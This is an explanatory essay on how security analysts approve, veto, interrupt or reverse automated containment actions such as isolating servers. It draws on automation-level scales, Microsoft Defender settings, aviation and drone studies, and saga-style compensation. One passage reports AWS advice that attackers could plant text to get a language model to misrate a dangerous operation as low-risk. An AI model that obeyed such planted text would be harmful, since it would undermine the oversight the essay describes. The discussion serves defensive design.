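# Human override of automated security decisions, before and after they take effect

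## Where a person can act on an automated security decision

Organisations defend their computers with software that watches for signs of attack and, increasingly, responds without waiting for anyone. An automated security action is a protective step that software both chooses and carries out. A person can still approve or veto the step before it runs, or end and reverse it afterwards. A policy document may describe both arrangements as "human oversight", but the person has very different things to decide in each.

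Containment means cutting off a suspected computer, account or address to stop an attack from spreading. Isolating a laptop is a typical example. The software cuts the laptop's network connections, usually except the one the security team uses to manage it, so the owner can still type but cannot reach email or shared files. Disabling an account stops a person, or a program that has its own account, from signing in. Blocking an address makes a firewall, the filter between a network and the outside world, discard traffic to or from one location on the internet. All three do damage when the system treats harmless activity as an attack, an error called a false positive, because they cut off an innocent employee as they would an intruder.

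Automated security decisions are supervised by analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The analysts work from alerts, which software raises when something looks suspicious. For common kinds of alert they keep a playbook, a prepared sequence of steps that software can run in part or in full. Not every security tool can take those steps. As Emge (2013) explains in *Cognitive Augmentation for Network Defense*, a US Air Force thesis, an intrusion detection system only raises an alert, while an intrusion prevention system uses the same detection methods and can also change the network. Override matters only for prevention systems, because an alert alone changes nothing that would need to be undone.

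### One action from alert to reversal

In a case adapted from Kang, Yun and Choi's *SecODD* (2026), engineers are moving files from the server that runs a company's online shop to a new storage system. The migration is fully approved, but nobody has entered it in the security system. It renames thousands of files in a few minutes. Many strains of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, also rename each file as they encrypt it. The security software classifies the migration as ransomware and isolates the server.

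The action begins with detection, when the software registers the mass renaming. At the decision stage, the software matches the pattern to ransomware and selects isolation as the response. A delay may follow. Depending on the company's settings, the software waits for an analyst's answer, waits for a fixed time, or proceeds immediately. Execution is the moment the action starts to change the system it applies to, in this case when the server's connections drop.

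The effects then spread. The migration halts partway, with only some of the files moved. Customers see error pages. Other programs that read from the server start to fail, and their owners look for faults that do not exist. Eventually someone discovers the error by connecting the outage to the isolation and the isolation to the migration. Finally, an analyst reverses the decision by releasing the server, and engineers repair whatever broke in the meantime.

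A mistaken decision does no harm until it is executed, so any delay before execution is the only time someone can correct it without consequences. An analyst may catch the mistake during that delay by looking at the alert and recognising the migration, or it may be discovered hours later. The first sign may well reach customer support before it reaches the SOC, because an isolated server looks like a success to the SOC.

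Assigning somebody to watch does not guarantee discovery either. Emge ran an experiment in which volunteer network administrators defended a small test network alongside an automated system, in twenty-minute sessions. At one setting, the software handled every alert itself and the administrator only had to monitor it. In one of those sessions, the software failed and 67.5 per cent of the alerts went unresolved. The administrator did not notice, despite having nothing else to do. This was one person in a small experiment, and the software failed to act, whereas in the migration case it acts wrongly.

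The migration therefore poses a practical question: what can a person still change, and at which moment?

### Four points of human power

Under an approval rule, the action runs only if a person says yes. In the migration case, the system selects isolation and waits. An analyst sees the alert, calls the storage team, learns about the migration and refuses, so the server stays online. It would also stay online if the analyst were at lunch, because the system does not act without approval. Waiting does no harm during a migration, but real ransomware would keep encrypting files until someone approved the isolation.

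A veto window is a fixed delay before an automated action runs, during which a person can cancel it. The analyst makes the same telephone call, but the action runs unless the analyst vetoes it before the delay ends. A timely veto has the same effect as refusing approval, and the shop's customers notice nothing. If no analyst responds to the alert, an approval requirement leaves a real attacker free, while a veto window lets an action based on a false positive go ahead.

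Interruption means stopping an action that has started but not finished. Isolating one server leaves little time to interrupt, because the connections drop almost as soon as the command arrives. Interruption is more useful for actions that take time or come in steps. Suppose the playbook isolates the server, then ends every user's session, then freezes the accounts that the shop's programs run under. An analyst who halts it after the isolation prevents the other two steps, but halting the playbook does not reconnect the server.

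Post-execution override is a person's decision to end or reverse an action that has already run. When the analyst releases the server, its network connection returns at once and the shop comes back online. This prevents further outage but can't undo the outage that has already happened. Release is also not a full undo, which would return the system to its state before the action, because the half-moved files stay that way until an engineer sorts them out.

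Research on robots offers a rough parallel. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of software that supervises a robot's controlling program. It checks each action in advance, monitors the action as it runs, and allows for interruption, rollback and human override. In 1,000 simulated trials, this design was no better than rival designs with advance checks at blocking forbidden actions before they ran. It was the only design to detect problems that arose after an action had begun, catching 61.3 per cent of them. The results are weak evidence about analysts in a SOC, because software made the checks and the robots were simulated. But the gap in detection has an obvious cause that would also apply to a human gatekeeper: someone who can only approve or reject an action before it runs cannot deal with what happens during it.

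### A scale from 1978

Engineers were sorting out these arrangements long before software isolated servers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers might jointly operate remote-controlled undersea vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors. Their scale of automation has ten levels, running from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the human. Most later work uses a shortened wording, which Inagaki (2003) reprints in *Adaptive Automation*. Three of its levels matter most for security:

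- At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
- At level 7, the computer acts and then necessarily informs the human.

At level 5 the human approves an action before the computer takes it, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, which makes it possible to override the action afterward. At level 8 the computer informs the human only on request, and at level 9 only when its program selects the event for a report. Otherwise, an analyst at those levels can reverse an isolation only after learning about it some other way, perhaps from a shop manager's complaint.

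On Inagaki's account, designs at level 6 and above break the principle that the human must remain the final authority, even though a person at level 6 can still veto the action. His example of level 6 is a system in some combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and flies the escape manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond. The designers built it for the pilot who fails to respond, and such a pilot is not deciding anything. A veto window likewise gives a person control only when they are there to use it, so an analyst who is asleep while the countdown runs has no control over the decision.

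This doesn't make level 5 the best choice everywhere. Inagaki also reports a computer simulation of an emergency at a nuclear power station, in which he and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for shutting off a coolant flow. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the job, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. The operators were also simulated, so this is modest evidence, but it suggests that moving from one level to the next trades one benefit for another.

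A more serious gap for security is that the scale has no level for interrupting or reversing an action. An isolation that an analyst can release with one click and one that takes two days to undo both sit at level 7, provided the software reports them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a broader criticism, calling the scale "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. It proposes measuring control and automation separately, so that a system can rate high on both. This criticism fits the migration case well, since a company can let software isolate servers instantly and still give its analysts a great deal of control if they have a quick and reliable way to release a server.

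The same paper describes a refinement from 2000 that splits automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Hardly anyone wants a person to approve each line of a server log before software reads it, so the dispute over override concerns the last two stages. A SOC can fully automate the first two and still keep a person at the later ones.

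A higher level number does not always mean more automation. At level 1 in Emge's experiment, the software answered every alert and then showed its decisions to the administrator, who could counter them. At level 8 it took no action. The system rated each alert by the likely impact of the attack, and the level set the rating at or above which the software handled an alert. The administrator handled the rest. At level 5, the software handled about three quarters of the alerts. Software on a single network can therefore act first on one alert and wait for a person on the next, and a claim that a SOC "keeps humans in control" may be true of only a quarter of its alerts.

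### In the loop and on the loop

Product descriptions and policy papers seldom cite Sheridan and Verplank's levels. Instead, they say that a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". "In the loop" usually means that the process cannot go forward without a person's approval. "On the loop" usually means that a person supervises a process that goes forward by itself. The second term is ambiguous, because the supervisor may be able to step in before the action or only after it.

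| Point | When it comes | If nobody responds | Level on the 1978 scale | Common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before execution | Nothing happens | 5 | In the loop |
| Veto window | Before execution | The action runs | 6 | On the loop |
| Interruption | During execution | The action finishes | None | Either |
| Post-execution override | After execution | The effects continue | 7, if a way back exists | On the loop |

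Two suppliers might each offer the online shop a security system with a human on the loop. The first system gives ten minutes' notice before isolating the server, so an analyst who recognises the migration in time can object and prevent the outage. The second isolates the server and then messages the analyst, so even an analyst who reads the message immediately can only shorten the outage. "Human on the loop" accurately describes both systems, so the buyer can't tell from that label whether the shop will go offline.

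Even a person who is "in the loop" may control very little of a decision. Inagaki describes three modes of Aegis, a US Navy system that defends ships against attack from the air. In manual mode the operator controls everything, and in fully automated mode the system defends the ship without intervention. In the mode between these, the whole process of delivering a weapon is automatic except that an operator must press the fire button. That operator is in the loop because no weapon is fired without their approval, but software has prepared everything they are approving. An analyst who sees "Ransomware detected: isolate server?" and two buttons is in much the same position.

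Military writers have stretched the terms further. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-linked research centre, define a human in the loop as one who has complete control to start or stop the automation, which covers interruption as well as approval. They define a human on the loop as having control "only over autonomy planning", which is the power to set the rules before any alert exists, not to veto or review a decision. In the online shop, the human's chance to save the migration would have come some days earlier, when an engineer could have entered it in the security system as approved work. Once the file names began to change, a person with that kind of control would have had no say.

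## Before execution: approval and time-limited veto

Under both an approval rule and a time-limited veto, an analyst decides whether an automated action should go ahead, and an answer given in time has the same effect. If the analyst doesn't answer, the action is not carried out under an approval rule, but it goes ahead under a veto rule once the window closes.

The wording on the screen can hide whether an action needs approval or will go ahead unless someone vetoes it. The difference is what the software does when nobody responds. If a request for approval expires after an hour and the software drops the action, this is an approval rule with a deadline. If the software goes ahead, it is a one-hour veto window, even if the button reads "Approve".

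A veto window limits how long an automated action can be delayed, whereas an approval rule delays it until someone answers. Approval can still be faster, because an analyst at the screen can approve isolating a machine within seconds, while a ten-minute veto window gives ransomware ten minutes to run unless the analyst can approve the action early.

### When nobody answers

Suppose the alert about the shop's server arrives at 3:00 a.m., when the only analyst on call is asleep. If real ransomware caused it, a system that needs approval can't stop the encryption until somebody wakes up, while one with a ten-minute veto window stops it at 3:10. If the migration caused it, waiting for approval does no harm, but the system with the veto window takes the shop offline, possibly until the office opens. The analyst would have slept through either alert, so the lack of a veto doesn't indicate which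 one it was.

Overload is different because the analyst answers some requests and not others. Suppose twelve requests reach one analyst within a minute and each takes five minutes to check. Under an approval rule, the analyst settles the last one after an hour, and if it is the real attack, the attacker has had an hour to act. Under ten-minute veto windows, the analyst settles two and the software executes the other ten unreviewed. An attacker who can set off false alarms can exploit either rule, by delaying approval of the response to the real attack or by getting the software to cut off the victim's own servers when a veto window expires.

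Requests can also queue before they reach a person. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, built a prototype for educational networks in which a small language model explains each medium-risk alert before an administrator approves or rejects the response. When they sent it eight such alerts and let the model handle one at a time, the longest wait in the queue was almost two minutes. If a veto period had started with the alert, that time would have passed before anyone had an explanation to read. Starting the period when the analyst receives the request avoids this but gives a real attacker the extra time.

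An attack can also cut the reviewer off, for instance by taking down the email or chat system that carries the requests. The reviewer's silence is then evidence that the attack is real, and the case for acting without a reply is strongest. This evidence is not conclusive, because an ordinary network fault or the security software itself can cause the same silence. If the software wrongly isolates the server that runs the SOC's chat, no veto can get through, so every later veto window closes without an objection. A system that checks whether its messages were delivered can at least distinguish an analyst who did not reply from one who never received the request.

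In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using a language model, can stall indefinitely if requests for human approval have no time limit. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back on a safe default, "typically blocking the operation". That default makes sense when an agent is about to delete data or send money. In security response, however, the operation is the protective step, so blocking it can leave an attacker connected. Approving the operation by default is also unsafe, because the alert may be a false positive.

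A SOC can, however, choose the meaning separately for each kind of alert. Huynh and colleagues' prototype sends high-risk alerts down a fast path that can contain the source without waiting, holds medium-risk responses for approval, and puts low-risk sources on a watchlist. The step that sorts alerts by risk therefore determines whether anyone is asked. AWS advises against leaving that step to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the request, because an attacker could plant text there that gets a dangerous operation rated as low-risk. Huynh and colleagues likewise use fixed rules to sort alerts, and the model cannot change the result.

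### Microsoft Defender's change of default

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a widely sold product that protects laptops and servers, investigates the affected computer when it raises an alert. It gives each piece of evidence one of three verdicts: malicious, suspicious or no threats found. It can then remove or disable what it found, which Microsoft calls remediation. Customers choose from five settings that determine whether it can do this without a person's approval. The table lists the settings as Microsoft documented them in 2024 in *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*.

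| Setting | Malicious verdict | Suspicious verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Runs at once | No rule given |
| Semi, approval for core folders | Waits if the file is in an operating-system folder, otherwise runs at once | Waits |
| Semi, approval for non-temporary folders | Runs at once if the file is in a temporary folder, otherwise waits | Waits |
| Semi, approval for any remediation | Waits | Waits |
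| No automated response | No investigation, so no action | No investigation, so no action |

The two middle settings use a file's location as a rough guide to how much damage a mistake would do. Removing a Windows system file could stop a computer from working, while losing a temporary file usually matters less. But Microsoft counts a user's downloads folder as temporary, so if an engineer ran the shop's migration tool from there and Defender judged it malicious, Defender would act without approval, even on a setting that requires approval for most files.

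Defender treats a pending action as rejected if nobody approves it within seven days, so "semi" is an approval rule with a deadline. Under "full", actions run before anyone can object, although a customer can undo them later. On the 1978 scale, Defender's customers choose between level 5 and level 7, and none of the five settings includes a veto window.

The settings also cover less than their names suggest. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* lists six possible results: quarantining a file, killing a process, stopping a service, disabling a driver, removing a scheduled task, and removing an entry in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Microsoft lists isolating a computer separately, with the responses that a person starts by hand. The "full" setting therefore allows the system to quarantine files and kill processes without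 notice, but not to isolate a server.

When Microsoft first offered automated investigation, any remediation needed approval by default. For customers who joined on or after 16 August 2020, Microsoft changed the default to "full" automation, which removed that requirement. *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on Microsoft's product blog, announced that existing customers who had signed up for preview features would also move to "full" from 16 February 2021. The post came out thirty days before the change, and customers could choose another level, so they in effect had a month to veto the loss of their approval rule. Customers who never read the post moved to "full", except for any groups of computers whose level they had already set themselves.

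The post gives two reasons. First, mistakes had become less of a worry because detection was more accurate and customers could now undo a remediation. Second, waiting had proved dangerous. According to israelcohen, Microsoft had seen thousands of cases in which customers on "full" contained a threat, while others on "semi" stayed at high risk because actions were left pending approval for so long.

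Microsoft published only one figure for the comparison: customers on "full" had 40 per cent more "high-confidence malware samples" removed than customers on lower levels. The figure is Microsoft's own, and the company gave no method in its post. Some of the gap follows from the rules alone, because an action that nobody approves within seven days removes nothing. Customers who chose "full" may also have had more computers or more malware. A more serious problem is that the figure counts only malware and leaves out the harmless files and programs that "full" removed by mistake, which are the losses an approval rule is meant to prevent. The figure is some evidence that people leave approval requests unanswered, but it can't show that customers were better off overall. Microsoft's documentation still included it in 2024, and still attributed it to data from "the past year".

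### Consent and exception in experiments

Aviation researchers have studied the same choice as one between management by consent, in which the automation acts only with the operator's permission, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator objects. A veto window is a form of management by exception. Reynolds's master's thesis, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (2009), cites research in which airline pilots generally preferred management by consent but switched to management by exception when the work was heavy, complex or rushed, which is when they would have had the least time to use a veto.

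People who must consent to an automated action may still miss a problem with it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction included incompatible goals. In others, the aircraft's automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation's proposed action. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

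According to *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the displays that would confirm what they expect instead of scanning all the instruments. For example, in some aircraft, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions the crew entered for the descent. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't look for it.

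This should concern anyone who designs approval requests for a SOC. An analyst might approve "Isolate server" without realising that the playbook will then freeze the accounts that the shop's programs run under. Listing every step in the request would help, since Olson and Sarter put part of the blame on poor feedback from the automation. The comparison is limited, though, because the pilots knew their aircraft and had followed the flight up to that point, whereas an analyst may never have heard of the server before the request arrives. The analyst may therefore have fewer expectations to be misled by, but also less knowledge to check the proposal against.

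Olson and Sarter tested only consent, so their experiment can't show whether exception would have done better. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two in 2002, with operators who each supervised up to four simulated drones. They varied the level of automation and the quality of the computer's advice. According to Cummings and Mitchell's summary in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, consent produced the best performance and the best situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next). The results for exception were mixed.

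It is less clear whether the advantage held in later studies. Cummings and Mitchell report that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference, while Reynolds reports that in it, exception led to a higher workload and poorer performance than consent. Reynolds then compared the two in a drone simulator with 24 students: eight trainee pilots, eight trainee air traffic controllers and eight students of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Reynolds found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness, but with so few people, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

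Cummings and Mitchell's experiment included a veto window. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission that ran at about four times normal speed. A different group of three used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, but up to 30 seconds before each step it displayed a box that let the operator veto that step. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with thirteen.

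During the missions, headquarters sometimes removed a target from the list and announced the change in a chat window. An operator who missed or forgot the message could let a drone destroy the wrong target. The online shop has a similar problem, where the storage team knows a reason to say no that does not appear in the alert. Across all versions, operators wrongly destroyed one target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones, a statistically significant difference. Operators with the veto window made more of these errors than those on the two intermediate versions, even though they had more time to watch the screen and scored best on questions about what was happening. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and doubt that management by exception is suitable where a wrong action would have very serious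 consequences.

The case against the veto window is weaker than this sounds. The differences between versions in wrong-target errors were not statistically significant, and operators on the most basic version, which showed the schedule only as a table of text, also made more of these errors than those on the intermediate versions. The experiment provides little evidence about approval. In the intermediate version that Cummings and Mitchell treat as the closest to consent, the computer only recommended changes to the schedule, and the operators still did the firing themselves. That version produced the worst overall scores in the busy sessions, largely because operators kept asking to postpone their targets, which added to their work.

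For a SOC, the effect of workload is the more dependable finding. Scores clearly fell when the number of unexpected events rose from seven to thirteen, while the effect of the software version was only marginally significant. An analyst with thirty seconds and one request might well remember that the storage team is moving files. With a dozen requests, the same analyst might miss the connection under either rule, and what happens to the server would then depend on whether the rule treats silence as approval or refusal.

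None of these experiments involved security analysts. Emge's network administrators did defend a network, but Emge varied how many alerts the software handled for them and did not compare approval with a veto window. Huynh and colleagues checked ten human-approval scenarios in 2026, and all ten ended as intended, but they tested only whether the software followed a decision. They ran no trial with administrators, so they did not test whether a working administrator would have made a good decision.

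### Approved but not yet executed

An approved action often doesn't run immediately. Suppose Defender finds malware on a laptop on Friday afternoon, the owner closes the lid, and an analyst approves the removal that evening. According to israelcohen, Defender queues actions for a computer it can't reach and triggers them as soon as the computer is available again. If the owner opens the laptop on Monday morning, the removal runs then. Nothing on the laptop has changed over the weekend, so in principle a person could still cancel the removal without harm, but only if the software allows it and someone thinks to do it.

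A veto window is harder to apply to a computer that is offline. If the ten minutes start on Friday, the window closes while the laptop is off, and the action runs on Monday with no further chance to object. If they start when the laptop reconnects, the analyst can decide based on Monday's facts, but any malware on the laptop has ten minutes on the company's network. A compromise would be to let the laptop connect only to the security team's systems until the window closes. That restriction is itself a form of containment, so someone has to decide whether it needs approval too.

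A long gap between approval and execution can also make an approval stale, meaning the facts behind it have changed. Many networks assign addresses temporarily. An analyst at a university might approve blocking an address at two o'clock because a student's compromised laptop is using it. By three, the network may have given that address to another student, and the block would cut off that student instead.

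The prototype by Huynh and colleagues guards against this by comparing the address with a whitelist, a list of addresses it must never block, when the alert comes in and again immediately before execution. The second check protects any address that an administrator has added in the meantime. At that point the software also confirms that the incident and the firewall rule are still in the expected state. These checks catch only changes that someone has recorded, so they would not protect the second student, whose laptop is on no whitelist, and would not have protected the shop's server, because nobody had entered the migration in the security system. The prototype can limit how long such mistakes last by setting its blocks to expire.

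The most extreme version is an approval given once for many future actions. AWS calls this a persistent trust grant. A reviewer approves a type of operation, and later operations that match it go ahead without being shown to anyone. A SOC might do this with a rule such as "always isolate a laptop that shows this pattern". The reviewer's judgment may be a year old by the time it is applied. AWS advises limiting each grant to a specific command or resource and keeping it revocable. It also advises either asking the reviewer to reconfirm high-risk grants at set intervals or not allowing such grants at all. Without these limits, that type of action is fully automated, even though a person once approved it.

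Finally, an approved action can fail. For example, an analyst may approve blocking an attacker, but the firewall returns an error and the attacker stays connected. If the software keeps only one status for the case, the analyst may mistake "approved" for "done" and move on to the next alert. Huynh and colleagues therefore record the human decision separately from the technical result, so a case can be both approved and failed.

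A crash in the middle of execution is worse, because it may be unclear whether the action took effect. When their prototype restarts, it checks the firewall for the expected rule and closes the case if the rule is there. If it can't confirm the rule, it puts the case on hold for a person to review. It doesn't repeat the action either way, since that could create a duplicate rule or repeat an effect outside the system. Both crash scenarios they tested ended as planned. But if the block never took effect, the attacker remains connected until someone reviews the case.

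Under a veto window, the dangerous failure is a veto that never reaches the software. The analyst recognises the migration and clicks "Cancel", but the software receives no message and isolates the server. Analysts need confirmation that an approved action ran or that a vetoed one was cancelled. Confirmation of a veto needs to arrive before the window closes, while there is still time to telephone someone who can stop the action another way.

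## After execution begins: stopping, undoing and compensating

Once the shop's server has lost its connections, a refusal or a veto comes too late. An analyst who recognises the migration at that point can still decide what the software does next and how long the server stays cut off. Engineers can often repair the server, but nobody can change what customers and other programs did while it was unreachable.

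People use "override" to mean stopping an action, undoing it or compensating for it, so a supplier who promises that analysts can override any automated action may be offering much less than the buyer expects.

### Four meanings of override

Suppose an analyst spots the mistake in the migration case while the three-step playbook is running, after it has isolated the server and ended every user's session.

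The quickest response is to stop the remaining steps, which here spares the accounts that the shop's programs run under. But stopping can do harm when one step has to be followed by another. A playbook that changes a database password must then give the new password to every program that uses the database. An analyst who stops it between those two steps locks the programs out, so it would be safer to let it finish or to restore the old password.

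The analyst can also end a continuing effect by releasing the server, unblocking an address or re-enabling an account. A terminated session has no continuing effect to end. Users sign in again, and any unsaved work is lost.

Restoring the earlier state is harder. An engineer could put back the half-moved files by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole server from before the migration, but this would also erase any orders that customers placed between the snapshot and the isolation. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, design guidance for cloud applications, warns that restoring the original state can overwrite changes made by other programs in the meantime. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for repairing AI-generated workflows, points out that returning to a clean checkpoint resets the system's own state but does not reverse external effects. If the shop had already emailed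 customers to confirm orders placed after the snapshot, restoring it would delete those orders, but the customers would still have the confirmations.

The company approved the migration, so its engineers would probably rather move the remaining files than return the ones they have already moved. A rollback can also make a system less safe. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents that manage computer infrastructure, gives the example of an agent rolling back a software release, which may reintroduce security vulnerabilities.

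When something can't be restored, the company can compensate, which means taking a further action to make up for the loss. For example, the shop might send a discount code to customers who saw error pages. The loss that remains after undoing and compensating is the residual harm.

People differ on which of these responses to choose. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons between written plans for recovering from harm that an AI agent had caused on a computer. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if they were less thorough. But when two people rated the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters were judging imaginary incidents on other people's computers, but in a real incident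 a security team and a shop manager could easily disagree about whether to reconnect the server at once or check it for malware first. It would help to settle beforehand who decides.

### Compensation and sagas

Database researchers dealt with half-finished work long before security playbooks existed. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. If a transaction fails, the database restores the original value of everything the transaction changed. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) explains that this works because the database controls all the data involved. A security playbook may change a firewall, an account directory and a supplier's inbox, and no single system controls all three.

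*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a different problem, that of long transactions holding database resources and delaying shorter ones. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other work run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions run to amend the completed part. In the version that *AtomicFaaS* describes, each step has its own compensating transaction, and after a failure the system runs them in reverse order.

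The same idea works for a security response. Suppose the software decides that an intruder has taken over the account of an employee who buys stock for the shop. It takes four steps, each with a compensation:

1. It blocks the internet address that the sign-in came from. An analyst can remove the block.
2. It disables the account. An analyst can re-enable it.
3. It cancels the employee's access key for a supplier's ordering system. The supplier can issue a new key.
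4. It emails the supplier to say that recent orders may be fraudulent. An analyst can send a correction.

The employee was in fact signing in from a hotel on a business trip. An analyst who discovers this after step 4 would start with the correction and work back to the firewall. The sequence matters because an employee who regained access before the supplier read the correction might place an order that the supplier then rejected. Microsoft notes, however, that some compensations can run in parallel, and that it may be better to begin with the system most sensitive to inconsistency.

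Even a complete set of compensations doesn't restore everything. The employee has a different key, and the supplier may have cancelled a genuine order before the correction arrived. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) accept that compensation produces a consistent state, but not necessarily the one that would have existed if the original transaction had never happened. Their example is a customer who returns a purchase. The shop can give a refund or store credit, but the sale may already have triggered an order for replacement stock and put the customer on a mailing list, and the shop must decide separately whether to reverse each of those. The alternative to compensation is to reverse every transaction that depended on the sale, directly or indirectly, and the number of these can grow uncontrollably.

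Korth and colleagues also describe a kind of mistake that closely matches the migration case. A transaction can go through with no sign of a problem in the system, then later turn out to be wrong for a reason outside it. Standard database recovery could not undo such a transaction because it treated completed work as permanent.

Some steps can't really be compensated for. Once an email has been sent, for example, a correction only adds a second one. Microsoft therefore advises designers to identify irreversible steps and place them after all the critical checks. In the purchasing example, that means emailing the supplier last, and perhaps asking a person to approve the email even if the other steps run automatically.

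Compensation can also fail. Korth and colleagues require a compensation to finish once it has started, because abandoning it would make no sense. Microsoft, however, advises designers to record progress so that a failed compensation can resume, to make every step safe to repeat, and to raise an alert when only a person can finish the job. Otherwise, the supplier might receive the correction while the employee's account stayed disabled, and everyone involved would believe the problem had been fixed.

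### What Defender can take back

The automated investigations in Microsoft Defender can't isolate a computer, but another Defender feature, automatic attack disruption, can. When signals from several sources together indicate an attack in progress, it can disable an account or isolate a computer, though isolation is still labelled a preview. It can also "contain" a user, which restricts the account on the computers that Defender protects without disabling it in the company's account directory.

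Microsoft claims a confidence level of at least 99 per cent for containment actions, based on its own production data. Even if that figure is accurate, analysts could have to reverse one containment in a hundred. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, an analyst does this by opening the incident, then either selecting the computer and releasing it or selecting the user and enabling the account. The analyst can also undo past actions from a central history.

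Microsoft says a security team can undo all of these automatic actions and so keeps "full control" of its systems. This claim is fair if undoing an action means ending its continuing effect. But undoing an action can't restore everything, because re-enabling an account doesn't recover the time its owner lost while locked out.

Microsoft says customers can undo "most kinds" of actions that follow an automated investigation, such as quarantining a file or stopping a service. If Defender can't undo an action from the history, no Undo button appears. Quarantine, which moves a suspicious file to a place where it can't run, is usually reversible. But Defender may fail to restore a file it quarantined as a potential network threat. This can happen when the file came from a shared folder and the computer no longer has the credentials to reach that folder.

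Analysts can also work on a computer directly through Live Response, a remote command session. Microsoft warns that actions taken this way can't be undone. Deleting a file manually in Live Response may therefore be harder to reverse than quarantining it automatically.

### When nobody reviews the action

Microsoft puts a time limit on automatic isolation, although its overview doesn't give the limit. The firewall blocks in Huynh and colleagues' prototype can also expire. An action with a time limit ends on its own if no one responds after it takes effect.

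An automatic expiry limits how long a false positive can keep a system offline, even if nobody intervenes. If the software mistakenly isolates the shop's server at 3:00 a.m. with a four-hour limit, the server comes back online at 7:00, while the only analyst is still asleep. Without the limit, it would stay offline until somebody noticed.

A four-hour limit also releases computers that the software was right to isolate. If real ransomware was running on the server, it may still be there when the isolation ends at seven. The limit works only if the security team can usually examine a server within four hours, or if the software checks for remaining signs of attack before it reconnects anything. An analyst who confirms the attack also needs a way to extend the isolation. The result is a mixed rule, under which the software may isolate a computer alone but needs a person's approval to keep it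 isolated beyond four hours.

Expiry can end only a continuing effect. It will unblock an address, but it won't bring back a deleted file or recall an email.

### Pausing instead of stopping

After the analyst releases the server, the software may isolate it again, because the migration renames more files as soon as it resumes. So the analyst needs to change how the software responds to the migration, as well as undo the first isolation.

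An emergency stop would turn off automated response altogether. The migration could then finish, but every other computer in the company would lose the same protection. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes this from an intervention, a temporary change after which the system takes over again. Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in a lorry. It may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just in front, so some drivers switch it off at junctions and sometimes forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a set time, then turn it back on and notify the driver.

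In the migration case, a person might suspend automatic isolation for this one server until six in the morning. The software would still raise alerts about the server and protect everything else.

Herrmann argues that people avoid emergency stops because the interruption is costly and the restart is slow, so they let a doubtful process run. The chapter supports this with examples but does not measure how often it happens. The same behavior is plausible in a SOC, where an analyst whose only option is to turn off all the automation may well leave one questionable isolation in place.

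Microsoft likewise tells customers to respond to a false positive by adding an exception for the harmless file or address, not by turning off automated investigation. An exception is much narrower than an emergency stop, but it stays in force after the problem has passed. Herrmann would call it a reconfiguration. An exception added for a migration tool one night could still be there a year later, when an attacker uses the same tool. A permanent change makes more sense if analysts keep having to make the same temporary one.

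Some faults call for an emergency stop. If the software is isolating one healthy computer after another, pausing it for a single server won't help. Kang and colleagues include a halt state for such cases that suspends the software and leaves it only minimal powers. The halt only prevents further isolations, so someone still has to release the computers that are already cut off.

### What an undo leaves behind

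An action can be simple to reverse and still cause permanent loss. The table lists seven actions, roughly in order of how much loss remains after a typical reversal.

| Action | Way back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked address | Remove the block | Visits and messages that never got through |
| Isolated laptop | Release it | Lost working time, interrupted uploads |
| Disabled account | Re-enable it | Missed deadlines, scheduled jobs that did not run |
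| Revoked credential | Issue a new one | Programs that fail until someone gives them the new one |
| Deleted data | Restore a backup, if there is one | The loss of anything added since the backup |
| Halted production line | Restart it | Spoiled material, late deliveries |
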